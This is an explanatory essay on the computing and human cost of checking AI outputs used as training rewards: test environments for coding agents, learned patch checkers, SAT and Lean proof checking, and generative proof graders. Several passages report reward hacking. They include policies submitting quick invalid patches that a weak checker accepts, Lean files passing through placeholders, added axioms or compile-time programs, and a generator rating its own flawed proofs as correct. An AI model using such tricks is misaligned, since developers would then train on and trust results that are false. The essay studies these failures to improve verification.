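The builders submitted an environment as ready in 34% to 47% of cases, and many of these environments did not work. Success also depends heavily on the project. *Change2Task* (2026) reports that RepoLaunch, the weakest of the four builders here, produced runnable tasks from 77% of a different collection of code changes. The builder in *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) had a success rate of 100% on small repositories but 57.5% on large ones. *RAT* (2026) reports that another builder had a 63% success rate on Python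 projects, at an average of $0.30 per repository.

*Change2Task* counts computing time and storage as well as model fees, and arrives at $1,917 for 900 tasks with a separate environment each, or $2.13 per task. Sharing environments among related tasks cut computing and storage costs by more than half, but the automation needed to arrange it cost twice as much, so the total fell only to $1,710. Barber and Denain heard much higher figures from people in the industry, $200 to $2,000 per task. One likely reason for the difference is that pipelines like *Change2Task* start from code changes that developers have already written and published, whereas a company that commissions a new task pays for that work.

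Building a task takes more time than running its tests until a developer has reused the task many times. With shared environments, *Change2Task* needed an average of 1.5 hours of computing to build each task. Spread over one group of eight rollouts, that comes to 675 seconds per check, over 40 times as long as Yuan and colleagues needed to compute a reward with Docker. A developer would have to use the task for about 360 checks, or 45 such groups, before testing took as much time as building. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different projects, but even a large error would not close the gap.

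Some repositories never become usable, however much a developer is willing to spend. *RepoLaunch* (2026) lists common reasons for failure: the tests need a password for an outside service, the project needs a database server, the build runs out of time or memory, or that version of the code doesn't work. Yuan and colleagues kept only the tasks that installed with the default commands, about 20,000 of 50,000. Zeng and colleagues report that private and older company code often has no usable tests. Sun and colleagues, who did not require a working environment, collected 16,600 tasks from 3,763 repositories. The largest of the three conventional datasets they compare with theirs has 6,500 tasks from 1,429 repositories.

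### Judging a patch by reading the code

Dockerless avoids building an environment by having a language model read the repository. The model receives the issue, the agent's patch and the developers' fix, which serves as an answer key. It first writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect, what the changed code should do, or what else might break. For each question, a separate copy of the model searches the repository with read-only commands and returns a short answer with evidence. The model then reads the patches and answers and predicts a single token, 1 for a correct patch or 0 for an incorrect one. The score is the probability of 1 relative to 0.

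In one case, an agent fixed a label's colour in the plotting library matplotlib differently from the developers, and its patch passed the real tests. DeepSWE Verifier, which does not inspect the repository, scored the patch 0.035. Dockerless confirmed that the change applied to both axes and scored it 0.996.

Zeng and colleagues trained Dockerless on 3,700 issues that already had environments. A larger model worked through the questions and verdicts, and they kept only the examples in which its verdict matched the results of the real tests. Someone still has to build environments for the training issues, but the trained checker can then judge patches in repositories that have none.

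Accuracy was measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 50%. Dockerless reached 81.0% on patches from SWE-bench Verified and 72.1% on a set covering several programming languages, compared with 66.7% and 62.9% for DeepSWE Verifier. With no questions, Dockerless still reached 78.3% on SWE-bench Verified, so exploring the repository, the slow part of the check, added only 2.7 points of its 14.3-point lead.

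They then trained a policy with GRPO for 50 steps, in groups of eight rollouts, using each of the three checkers in turn. The policy had already been trained to imitate 4,000 rollouts that Dockerless selected from a pool of 16,000. The table shows the share of issues the policy solved on three benchmarks. All final scores are based on real tests.

| Reward during training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
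|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| DeepSWE Verifier | 60.6% | 47.3% | 34.1% |
| Dockerless | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| Real tests | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the policy trained with Dockerless scored 62.0% and the one trained with real tests scored 62.4%, a difference of two issues out of 500. Training with Dockerless gained only seven issues, and training with real tests gained nine. The sampling error of a score on 500 issues is about two percentage points, or ten issues, so the experiment is too small to establish that Dockerless teaches a policy as much as real tests do. On the Multilingual benchmark, training with Dockerless gained 2.3 points, compared with 3.6 for real tests. The policy trained with real tests also worked inside full environments during its rollouts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

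Working without an environment hurts performance more clearly in some languages. In the imitation stage, a policy that learned from rollouts in full environments solved 7 percentage points more of the Rust issues and 13 points more of the C issues than one that learned without them. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to compiler messages, which an agent sees only if the project can be built, though they caution that two languages are limited evidence.

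### Simulating the test run

Dockerless replaces the final check, but an agent also runs programs while it works, for example to reproduce a bug. The earlier learned checker SWE-RM still relied on containers during rollouts, but in *SWE-World*, Sun and colleagues replaced the agent's runs as well as the final check. Their system executes simple commands, such as opening or editing a file. When the agent tries to run the project's code, a language model predicts what the program would print. After the agent submits its patch, a second model reads the issue, the developers' fix, the patch and the text of the tests. It reasons in writing, then writes a simulated test report and gives a reward of 0 or 1.

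The simulated test run is much less reliable than a real one. The second model, with 32 billion parameters, agreed with the real tests on 75.4% of patches, and a version with 72 billion agreed on 77.0%. The smaller model accepted 77% of the patches that passed the real tests and, judging by the precision that Sun and colleagues report, about 27% of those that failed. Agents also do worse with simulated program output. One agent solved 68.4% of SWE-bench Verified when it could run code, but 60.2% when the larger model predicted the output and 55.2% when the smaller one did.

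Despite these errors, the simulation produced useful training data. Sun and colleagues collected 5,700 successful rollouts in SWE-World and 5,700 in Docker, then trained a policy to imitate each set. The policy trained on simulated runs solved 52.2% of SWE-bench Verified, and the one trained on Docker runs solved 51.4%. Reinforcement learning with simulated rewards raised the first policy's score to 55.0%. Sun and colleagues compare this result with other groups' agents, such as one that trained in Docker and scored 54.6%, but not with a matched run of their own that used real tests. The result is therefore weaker evidence than the Dockerless experiment about how much a policy loses when a model replaces the tests.

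The simulated check became less reliable when it used less computation. Sun and colleagues tried a version of the second model that gave its verdict without reasoning first, which saves most of the text it has to generate. With equal training data, this version was 57.8% accurate, against 71.2% with reasoning. When they used such a model for rewards, the policy's rollouts became drastically shorter after about 20 steps, because the policy had learned to submit quick, invalid patches that the checker accepted.

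Neither system shows a learned checker saving time on each check, but a learned checker can do so when one real check requires many runs. In *RM -RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a newly written test works, whether it exercises more of the program, and whether it catches more artificial bugs. Checking the last of these by execution requires running the tests against many altered copies of the program. One of their models judged every sample in under three hours, while building and running everything took several days. The best model had an average F1 score of 0.69 out of 1, a measure that combines precision and true positive rate. Bruches and colleagues did not try it as a reward in training. A learned checker could save even more time on machine-learning programs that run for hours.

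### What the tests miss

Test suites also make errors, though the comparisons so far treat the real tests as correct. Their errors are mostly accepting wrong programs, whereas answer matchers mostly err by rejecting right answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which using 80 times as many tests for a set of short programming problems lowered the measured success rates by up to 29%. In another, an automated attacker looked for patches that were known to be wrong but passed the tests, and found one for 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. Better tests are hard to generate automatically. When language models wrote replacement tests to close such gaps, 62% of the new tests were defective and rejected the developers' own fix.

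Tests from real projects can also be too strict. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI audits SWE-Bench Pro, one of the benchmarks in the Dockerless table, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the task description never mentions, and others cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix passes. OpenAI explains that developers write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests aren't necessarily a fair standard for other solutions. Such an audit adds to the one-time work of setting up a reliable check. After an automated filter flagged 286 tasks, five engineers reviewed each one.

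Ordinary tests cannot detect some flaws. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that patches that pass all of a project's tests can be incorrect, and a correct patch may still be badly written. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 patches by AI agents without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already adopted, and accepted only 68% of these. After adjusting for that strictness, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

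Some patches were rejected over style or a project's conventions, which matter to maintainers but don't make a program wrong. Others failed to fix the issue or broke other code, which the two groups of tests are supposed to detect. METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches, because they dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after comments. Maintainers' verdicts would be a better reward than test results for training agents to write such patches, but they are scarce. The 296 reviews would have supplied a little over half of the 512 verdicts needed for a single training step of DeepSeek-R1.

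## What does it cost to check a proof by machine?

Unlike a test suite, a formal proof covers every case, and a program can check each step, so nobody has to read it. The work of checking depends on how much detail the proof contains. For one widely used kind of proof, checking takes longer than finding the proof did.

### Proofs that leave out the reasons

A SAT solver decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once ("SAT" is short for satisfiability). Each condition, or clause, is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must be true. Engineers use SAT solvers to verify hardware, and mathematicians use them to work through huge numbers of cases. If all the clauses can hold together, the solver outputs values for the variables, and a checker confirms them by reading each clause once. If they can't, the solver's answer needs a proof, because it rules out every possible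 combination of values.

The proof is a list of new clauses. In the simplest case, each one follows from the clauses before it, and the last is an empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, give an example with eight clauses and four variables. With the variables renamed A to D, three of the clauses are:

- clause 1: A or B or not C
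- clause 3: B or C or not D
- clause 6: A or C or D

The solver's first step adds the clause "A or B". To check this step, the checker sets both A and B to false. Clause 1 then makes C false, clause 6 makes D true, and clause 3 fails. A and B therefore can't both be false, so the new clause is sound.

DRAT, the standard format for such proofs, records the new clause but not the numbers 1, 6 and 3. The checker therefore has to search all the clauses for one that fixes a value, then search again using that value, and repeat this until it reaches a contradiction. This is easy with eight clauses, but real problems can have millions, and confirming a single step may take thousands of these deductions. Baek, Carneiro and Heule (2021) estimate in *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication* that checking a DRAT proof typically takes about twice as long as solving the original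 problem.

The solver knows which clauses it used when it adds a new one, so in principle it could record them. But for some kinds of step, working out the exact list is intricate and slow, and the effort is wasted if the formula turns out to be satisfiable. DRAT's designers wanted solver developers to adopt the format, so they kept the work required of them to a minimum. Checking is slow relative to solving partly because of that choice.

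### Adding the hints

The LRAT format adds the missing numbers. Its version of the first step above ends with the hints "1 6 3", so the checker visits those three clauses in that order and ignores the rest. According to Baek and colleagues, checking an LRAT proof takes negligible time compared with solving the problem.

Some program still has to find the hints. Usually, a fast program searches the DRAT proof and writes an LRAT version, which a simpler checker then confirms. The fast program works backwards from the empty clause, so it can skip the many steps that contributed nothing. Users don't have to trust this program, because wrong hints would make the second check fail. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues wrote two of these simpler checkers and used other software to prove them correct. This makes the result more trustworthy, but the search for hints is still slow.

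Baek and colleagues reduced the search with a compromise called FRAT, in which the solver records only the hints that are easy to produce. In their tests, this cut the median time to produce an LRAT proof by more than 84% and added little or no solver time.

A later version of the solver CaDiCaL writes complete LRAT proofs itself. Heule and Scheucher (2024), in *Happy Ending*, used it to settle an old geometry question about how many points in a plane, with no three on a line, guarantee an empty hexagon, which is a convex hexagon with corners at six of the points and no other point inside. An arrangement of 29 points without one was already known. They wrote clauses describing 30 points with no empty hexagon and proved that these clauses cannot all hold.

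The problem was split into 312,418 cases. For each case, the solver sent its proof to a checker running on another core, without saving it to a file first. The checker finished as soon as the solver did, so checking added very little to the elapsed time. The whole computation, including the checks, took about 17,300 hours of processor time, or roughly 17 hours when spread over 1,000 machines.

Hints make a proof longer. The LRAT proofs, which include hints, took 180 terabytes, and Heule and Scheucher estimated that DRAT versions, which don't, would have taken 78. The checker read each step as it arrived, so nobody had to store the proofs. But checking occupied a second core, so it added more to the total computing time than to the waiting time.

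### What Lean does with a proof

Most AI systems that write formal proofs use Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. A Lean proof is usually written as a series of tactics, commands that reduce the current goal to simpler ones. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) describes how Lean checks such a proof. In a stage called elaboration, Lean carries out each tactic, finds the library theorems it needs and builds a complete proof with every step spelled out. A small program called the kernel then checks this proof against the rules of Lean's logic. If a tactic has a bug and builds a faulty proof, the kernel should reject the proof.

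The length of a written proof is a poor guide to how long it takes to check, because a short tactic can require a lot of computation. In an example from *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026), the entire written proof that 2m + 1 − (2n + 1) equals 2(m − n) is the single word "grind", a command for Lean to search for a proof. Like a DRAT step, it leaves the checking program to find the reasons.

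Lean proofs rely on Mathlib, a shared library of more than 250,000 theorems. Loading it takes several seconds, often longer than checking the proof. Two systems built to check large numbers of proofs, Kimina Lean Server and AXLE, save this time by keeping Mathlib in memory. Xin and colleagues, who built AXLE, compared both with ordinary Lean on 5,000 AI-written proofs of competition problems. Each system ran on a machine with eight processor cores and checked eight proofs at a time.

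| System | Median time per proof | Slowest tenth took at least | Proofs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina | 0.75 s | 6.4 s | 2.13 |
| AXLE | 1.05 s | 6.0 s | 2.09 |
| Lean, restarted for each proof | 5.14 s | 9.8 s | 1.03 |

All three systems gave the same verdicts, accepting 4,708 proofs, rejecting 287 and failing to finish five within the 150-second limit. AXLE's median time is slightly longer because it runs each proof in a separate process, so that a crash or a leftover definition can't affect the next one.

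AXLE completed 2.09 proofs per second on eight cores, so a check took 3.8 core-seconds on average. At the made-up rental price of 3.6 cents per core-hour used earlier, a check costs about 0.004 cents, or 2% of the cost of the rollout in that example. Sending more proofs at once doesn't increase throughput when every core is busy. With 16 proofs in progress, AXLE still completed 2.09 per second, but the median wait rose to 4.7 seconds.

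### Slow proofs and time limits

The average check takes nearly four times as long as the median because a few proofs are extremely slow. The five unfinished proofs made up only one in a thousand proofs but used 750 core-seconds, about 4% of the total.

Slow proofs matter much more when a training step has to wait for all its rewards. Suppose a developer needs 512 verdicts for a step, as DeepSeek-R1 did, and checks all the proofs at once on 512 cores. Half the verdicts arrive within about a second. But if one proof in a thousand runs to the 150-second limit, 40% of batches contain at least one that does, and the whole step then takes 150 seconds. The cores are idle for about 97% of that time. Renting more cores wouldn't shorten the wait, because every proof already has its own.

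A shorter time limit reduces the time spent on checking, but it also rejects correct proofs that are slow to check. A five-second limit would have cut off more than a tenth of the checks on AXLE's machine. Kim and Yun tested how the limit affects training by running reinforcement learning on a seven-billion-parameter policy, using limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds.

The policy trained with the five-second limit did worst, because even fairly simple proofs often ran out of time, so too few attempts earned a reward. The other limits gave much better results, and 15 seconds was the best overall. Limits of 10 and 15 seconds sometimes beat 30, even though they rejected more proofs. Kim and Yun suggest that a tighter limit trains the policy to write short, direct proofs, which also contain fewer mistakes. Their policy wrote only Lean code, with no reasoning in ordinary language, so the length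 of its output depended only on the proof. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one policy and four limits. A policy trained this way may also do worse on theorems that have only slow proofs, since it never receives a reward for them.

Kim and Yun also got more information from each check. When a proof fails, Lean reports where, so they penalised the tactics before the first error less than the ones from the error onwards. This took almost no extra computation. On MiniF2F, a set of competition problems in Lean, the policy's success rate with 64 attempts per problem rose by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points when the reward depended only on whether the whole proof passed.

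### Proofs that compile without proving anything

A Lean file can compile without proving the intended theorem. It may contain "sorry", a placeholder that Lean accepts with a warning in place of a proof. It may also add an axiom that assumes the result, or prove an easier theorem under the same name. A policy rewarded for every file that compiles would learn these tricks. AXLE's proof checker, verify_proof, therefore compares each file with a separate copy of the intended statement and rejects placeholders and unapproved axioms. According to Xin and colleagues, these precautions take little more time than compiling the file.

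A more elaborate trick can still get past verify_proof. Lean lets a file run its own programs during compilation, and such a program can add a theorem that the kernel has not checked. Two stricter tools, SafeVerify and Comparator, guard against this by rechecking every declaration. Xin and colleagues ran all three tools on 1,000 requests from AXLE's users, four at a time on a 16-core machine.

| Tool | Median time per proof | Total time for 1,000 | No verdict within 10 minutes |
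|---|---|---|---|
| verify_proof | 0.97 s | 2.6 hours | 0 |
| SafeVerify | 10.1 s | 10.3 hours | 1 |
| Comparator | 95.7 s | 42 hours | 62 |

verify_proof rejected all 880 of the proofs that Comparator rejected, so its false positive rate in this sample was zero, with Comparator as the reference checker. But the requests came from ordinary users who had little reason to try to get false proofs accepted, and Xin and colleagues wrote false proofs that verify_proof accepts. The sample doesn't show how often a policy would find such a proof after many thousands of training steps.

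### Millions of lines

Proofs that contain long calculations can take far more than a few seconds to check. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) confirms a conjecture in number theory for all numbers up to that size. The kernel repeats the calculation in 3,524 pieces, and each piece has to match the output of an independent Python program. Running all the checks after every change to the project would exceed the free computing allowance for automatic testing, so the project rechecks only its general lemmas each time and relies on stored records for the 3,524 pieces.

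A much larger example appeared on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The proof has 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, compiled it in 52 hours and 12 minutes on 20 cores, with Mathlib already compiled. That is at most 1,044 core-hours, or about $38 at the invented price. The time covers both elaboration and the kernel's check.

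Checking the fully expanded proof took much less time. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that nanoda, an independently written kernel, accepted it in 27 minutes and 42 seconds. The two times come from different machines, so they don't give an exact ratio, but the gap resembles the one between DRAT and LRAT. Most of the work is filling in the details, after which the check is quick.

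This makes it practical to check an important proof with several kernels, which helps because a bug in one checker is unlikely to appear in another that different people wrote separately. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a brief surge in 2026 in the number of bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers, after AI models became very good at finding them. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness, and it also accepted the Riemann proof.

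Writing a formal proof used to take so much labour that few people did it. Computational Complexity (2026) mentions the "de Bruijn factor", the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the version written for people, and suggests that it is probably very large in theoretical computer science. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that formalising OpenAI's 166-page paper on the equations of fluid flow would once have taken 132,800 hours of human work. The estimate uses an old rule of thumb of 40 hours per textbook page and assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. Because this compares hours of human labour with hours on a clock, it shows a large saving in time but doesn't give the ratio of the costs.

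### What the kernel settles

A critic named Nielsen soon pointed out that Alpöge's files for the Riemann proof define one of the geometric conditions as "true", so every object satisfies it. Nielsen concluded that the proof was an empty tautology.

Schiller traced all 1,478,219 definitions, theorems and other items on which the result depends. The condition is always true, and the proof passes through it, but Nielsen's conclusion doesn't follow. A proof can include a pointless step such as 2 = 2 and still be valid. An empty condition would be a problem if the final theorem held only for objects that met an impossible requirement, but this theorem has no such premise. It states the Riemann hypothesis itself and depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. If the kernel works correctly, its acceptance settles whether the theorem follows, whatever the names of the intermediate definitions suggest.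 Nielsen's observation does show that a reader won't learn from this condition why the hypothesis is true.

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what people intended. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) explains that a successful check proves the statement as written, given its definitions, imported results and axioms. Discussing large AI proofs, Rute (2025) listed several ways the meaning can go wrong, including a faulty definition and code that changes what a symbol stands for. SAT solvers have the same limitation. Heule and Scheucher had no machine-checked proof that their original clauses described the hexagon problem correctly.

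A formal theorem can differ subtly from the intended one. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, describe such a mismatch in the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. In the formal theorem, the density inside a ball of radius r is at most π/√18 + c/r, where c may differ for each packing, whereas the intended theorem has a single c for all packings.

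Others are more obvious when you read the statement. *ProofVMM* (2026) reports an audit of ten projects in a campaign to find faster ways of multiplying whole numbers. In two projects marked "Proved", the formal statements covered only fixed sets of numbers or finite tables, although the goal was a general result.

### Who reads the statements?

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all with Lean proofs. Kallel and El Louadi measured how much of this material a person would have to read. The statements, which need an expert's judgement, came to 55.6 kilobytes. The proofs, which Lean's kernel checks, came to 20.6 megabytes, 379 times as much.

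The statements are short, but they aren't easy to audit because they contain 218 definitions of their own, often for concepts that Mathlib already defines. For example, the statement about the closest vector problem, a question about grids of points, includes its own versions of Turing machines and the class NP. Another result is a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns algebraic structures built from infinite groups. Its statement is only 223 lines long, but it contains 22 definitions, and an auditor has to compare each one with its usual meaning. Kallel and El Louadi expect this to take days for a specialist who also reads Lean fluently, and there are very few such people.

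The human audit can therefore cost far more than the machine check. OpenAI's models used less than $2,000 of computation per problem. If a specialist spent three days on a statement at a hypothetical $100 an hour, the audit would cost $2,400, more than producing the result.

Kallel and El Louadi argue that free proof checking moves the burden to expert readers instead of removing it. They compare the August results with one from May, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points. Five mathematicians published a simplified and checked version of that argument the same day, and other researchers soon accepted it. The Connes result, by contrast, was still in dispute four weeks after its release. In its records, OpenAI described the August proofs as "agent-reviewed", meaning that an AI system had reviewed them.

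The dispute is weaker evidence than it seems. Critics doubted that the groups in the proof satisfied one of the conjecture's conditions. But the formal statement includes that condition, defined in the standard way, and the kernel had checked that the groups satisfy it. The objection could succeed only if the checker had a bug. A specialist's reading would help determine whether the other definitions are right.

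They also argue that no program could ever take over the audit. Before a formal method can compare a formal statement with an informal question, someone has to write the question formally, and the same doubt then applies to that version. This rules out a formal proof that the statement is faithful. A language model can still read both versions and give an opinion, but it can make mistakes, as it can when it grades a proof in ordinary language.

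The audit takes much less work if the statement uses definitions that experts have already examined. Mathlib contained the statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone had a proof, so the Lean and Mathlib communities could certify both the statement and the 17-million-line proof one day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly the theorem stated in Mathlib.

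In training, the developer usually chooses the statement and the policy supplies only the proof, so one audit of the statement covers every attempt to prove it. That audit can still cost far more than checking the proofs. Kim and Yun trained on 10,000 examples. At a hypothetical $20 per statement, an expert audit would cost $200,000 in total, while checking eight proofs of each statement with AXLE would cost about $3 in processor time.

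Training can tolerate many formal statements that mistranslate the original textbook problem. If the statement is still a reasonable theorem, a policy that proves it has reasoned correctly and should be rewarded. A mistranslation does harm when it makes the statement false, so that every attempt fails, or trivial, so that every attempt passes. A group of attempts that all receive the same reward gives GRPO no training signal.

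## When does a grading model use more compute than the model it grades?

When there is no answer key, test suite or formal statement, a developer can have a language model grade answers such as a proof in ordinary language or a report on a scientific question. The grading model usually runs on the same kind of chip as the model it grades, so arithmetic operations are a reasonable unit for the ratio of their compute. That ratio depends on the grader's size, how many times it judges each answer and how much it writes.

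### Reading and writing

A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes. A reward model as large as the policy therefore does about as much arithmetic to read an answer as the policy did to write it, but it needs much less GPU time. The reward model has the whole answer from the start, so the GPU can process thousands of tokens in parallel. The policy must write one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The GPU must fetch all the policy's parameters from memory for each new token, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic.

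Suppose the policy and the reward model each have 8 billion parameters, which take up 16 gigabytes, and run on a GPU that can fetch 3.2 trillion bytes and perform 400 trillion operations per second. The policy fetches all its parameters for each token, which takes 5 milliseconds, so it writes a 10,000-token answer in 50 seconds. The reward model reads that answer in 0.4 seconds, using 160 trillion operations. Developers narrow this gap by having the policy write many answers at once, so that each fetch serves all of them. With 50 answers in progress, each uses one GPU-second. Grading an answer then takes 0.4 times as much GPU time as writing it, although both still take the same number of operations.

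A generative judge loses much of this advantage because it has to write as well as read.

### Counting the tokens

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, estimate the computation for an answer as twice the model's parameters times the number of tokens it writes. Applying the same count to the judge, and including the tokens it reads, gives

cost ratio = judgments per answer × (judge's parameters ÷ policy's parameters) × (tokens read + tokens written per judgment) ÷ tokens in the answer

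Suppose a policy with 32 billion parameters writes a 10,000-token answer to a 500-token question. A judge with 8 billion parameters reads both and writes 1,500 tokens. The ratio of the judge's compute to the policy's is 1 × 0.25 × 12,000 ÷ 10,000, or 0.3. If the judge is instead as large as the policy, writes 9,500 tokens and judges each answer four times, the ratio is 4 × 1 × 20,000 ÷ 10,000, or 8.

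Developers can reduce the number of tokens the judge reads, since many policies reason at length before stating a short solution. If the 10,000 tokens contain a 1,000-token solution and the small judge reads only that and the question, its ratio falls from 0.3 to 0.075. When a judge assesses the same answer several times, the server can also store and reuse the result of the first reading. The formula is approximate because it ignores the policy's own reading of the question and the extra arithmetic that very long texts require. It also gives reading and writing equal weight, so it overstates the GPU time of a judge that mostly reads.

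### A grader for written proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write proofs in ordinary language, with a generative judge supplying the reward. The judge, which they call the verifier, reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults, and scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or missing details, and 0 if it is fatally flawed. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs on this scale. The verifier's training reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and theirs, provided its output followed the required format.

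Under this reward, a verifier that gave a bad proof 0 received full marks even if it had invented the faults it listed. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses too, and trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The meta-verifier's average grade for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the verifier's scores stayed the same. The benefit was more trustworthy criticism, which a model can use to revise a proof.

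The proof generator began as a copy of the verifier and trained on the verifier's scores. When asked to write and assess a proof in one go, the generator tended to call its proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded accurate self-assessment as well:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score is high only if the generator predicts the verifier's score and describes real faults. The generator receives 0.24 for a worthless proof if its self-assessment fully discloses the faults, but nothing if it rates the same proof perfect. Each rollout needs at least two judgments, one of the proof and one of the self-assessment. The generator and verifier are the same size, so grading uses more compute than generation if each judgment takes more than half as many tokens as the rollout.

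### Better policies need more checking

Shao and colleagues increased the amount of checking as the generator improved, because its remaining mistakes became harder to find. A single analysis by the old verifier could miss them, and a verifier that no longer detects the mistakes can't help the generator correct them.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models grade one another's answers in *Variation in Verification*. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Strong models' errors are harder to notice because these models more often make one early mistake and reason consistently from it, while weak models often contradict themselves.

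If repeated judgments were independent, three would be enough to flag 97% of the weaker model's wrong answers at least once. Flagging the same share of the stronger model's wrong answers would take 19. But rejecting every answer that is flagged even once also discards many right ones. If a right answer had a 95% chance of passing each judgment, a hypothetical figure, only 38% of right answers would pass all 19. More judgments therefore help only if something filters out the mistaken rejections, which the meta-verifier can do.

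Shao and colleagues used both steps to label new proofs automatically:

1. The verifier analyses each proof several times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier assesses it several times, and a majority decides whether the criticism is valid.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, that score becomes the label.
4. If no valid criticism remains, the proof gets 1.
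5. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

In an invented example with 16 analyses, half of which report a fault, and eight assessments of each reported fault, one label takes 80 judgments. The procedure relies on faults being easier to confirm than to find, as in the argument about hidden flaws. In the last two rounds of training, the automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and they agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks. Training on these labels produced a better verifier, which could catch more of the subtle mistakes in a single analysis. Much of the extra checking is therefore done once, for training, and improves every later judgment.

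### Sixty-four analyses of each proof

Shao and colleagues did far more checking when they applied the finished model to the hardest competition problems. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times, making 4,096 analyses in all. It then took the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and paired each with eight of its analyses, prioritising those that reported faults. It wrote a revised proof from each pair, so every round produced 512 new proofs. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 analyses, or after 16 rounds.

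If every revised proof also gets 64 analyses, a round takes 32,768 analyses, and a full search takes about half a million for a single problem. The same model wrote and checked the proofs, so the ratio of checking compute to writing compute is 64 times the tokens per analysis divided by the tokens per proof. If an analysis takes half as many tokens as a proof, checking uses 32 times as much compute as writing. Checking would use less compute than writing only if an analysis took less than 1/64 as many tokens as a proof.

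The search solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Experts, rather than the verifier, graded the final proofs. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 analyses. On problems it didn't fully solve, the model usually identified the real faults in its proofs.

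These ratios come from solving difficult problems after training. One step of DeepSeek-R1's training has 512 rollouts, so applying 64 analyses to each would take 32,768 judgments. Using many judgments to label a limited set of proofs, and far fewer for each reward, keeps the compute for training itself manageable.

### Judging against voting

When a problem has a short final answer, a model can solve it many times and return the most common answer. This method, called majority voting, needs no judge. The alternative is best-of-n selection, in which a judge scores every solution and the model returns the highest-scoring one.

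Earlier comparisons gave both methods the same number of solutions and didn't count the computation used for judging, which favoured the judge. Singhi and colleagues instead gave both methods the same amount of computation. In their main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B solved problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and a version of the same model fine-tuned for grading judged the solutions. A judgment could be up to twice as long as a solution, so they counted each judgment as two units of computation and each solution as one.

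With 32 judgments per solution, the judge matched voting with a quarter as many solutions. But each of those solutions took 65 units of work in total, so the judge needed about 16 times as much computation. Even with the best split between solutions and judgments they tried, it needed eight times as much. The headline figure of "up to 8×" comes from this experiment, and the multiple varied widely in the others:

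| Model and problems | Compute to match voting's best result | Further gain | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | nearly double | 256× |

The multiples compare each method with voting at the point where more solutions stop helping (around 128 in the main experiment). Beyond that point, extra solutions rarely change which answer is most common. A judge can still choose a correct answer that appears only once or twice, so it helps most on hard problems, such as those in AIME, a harder competition.

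The true multiples are higher, because Singhi and colleagues counted only the tokens the judge writes. If reading a solution takes as many operations as writing one, and the server rereads the solution for each judgment, 32 judgments bring the work per solution to 97 units instead of 65.

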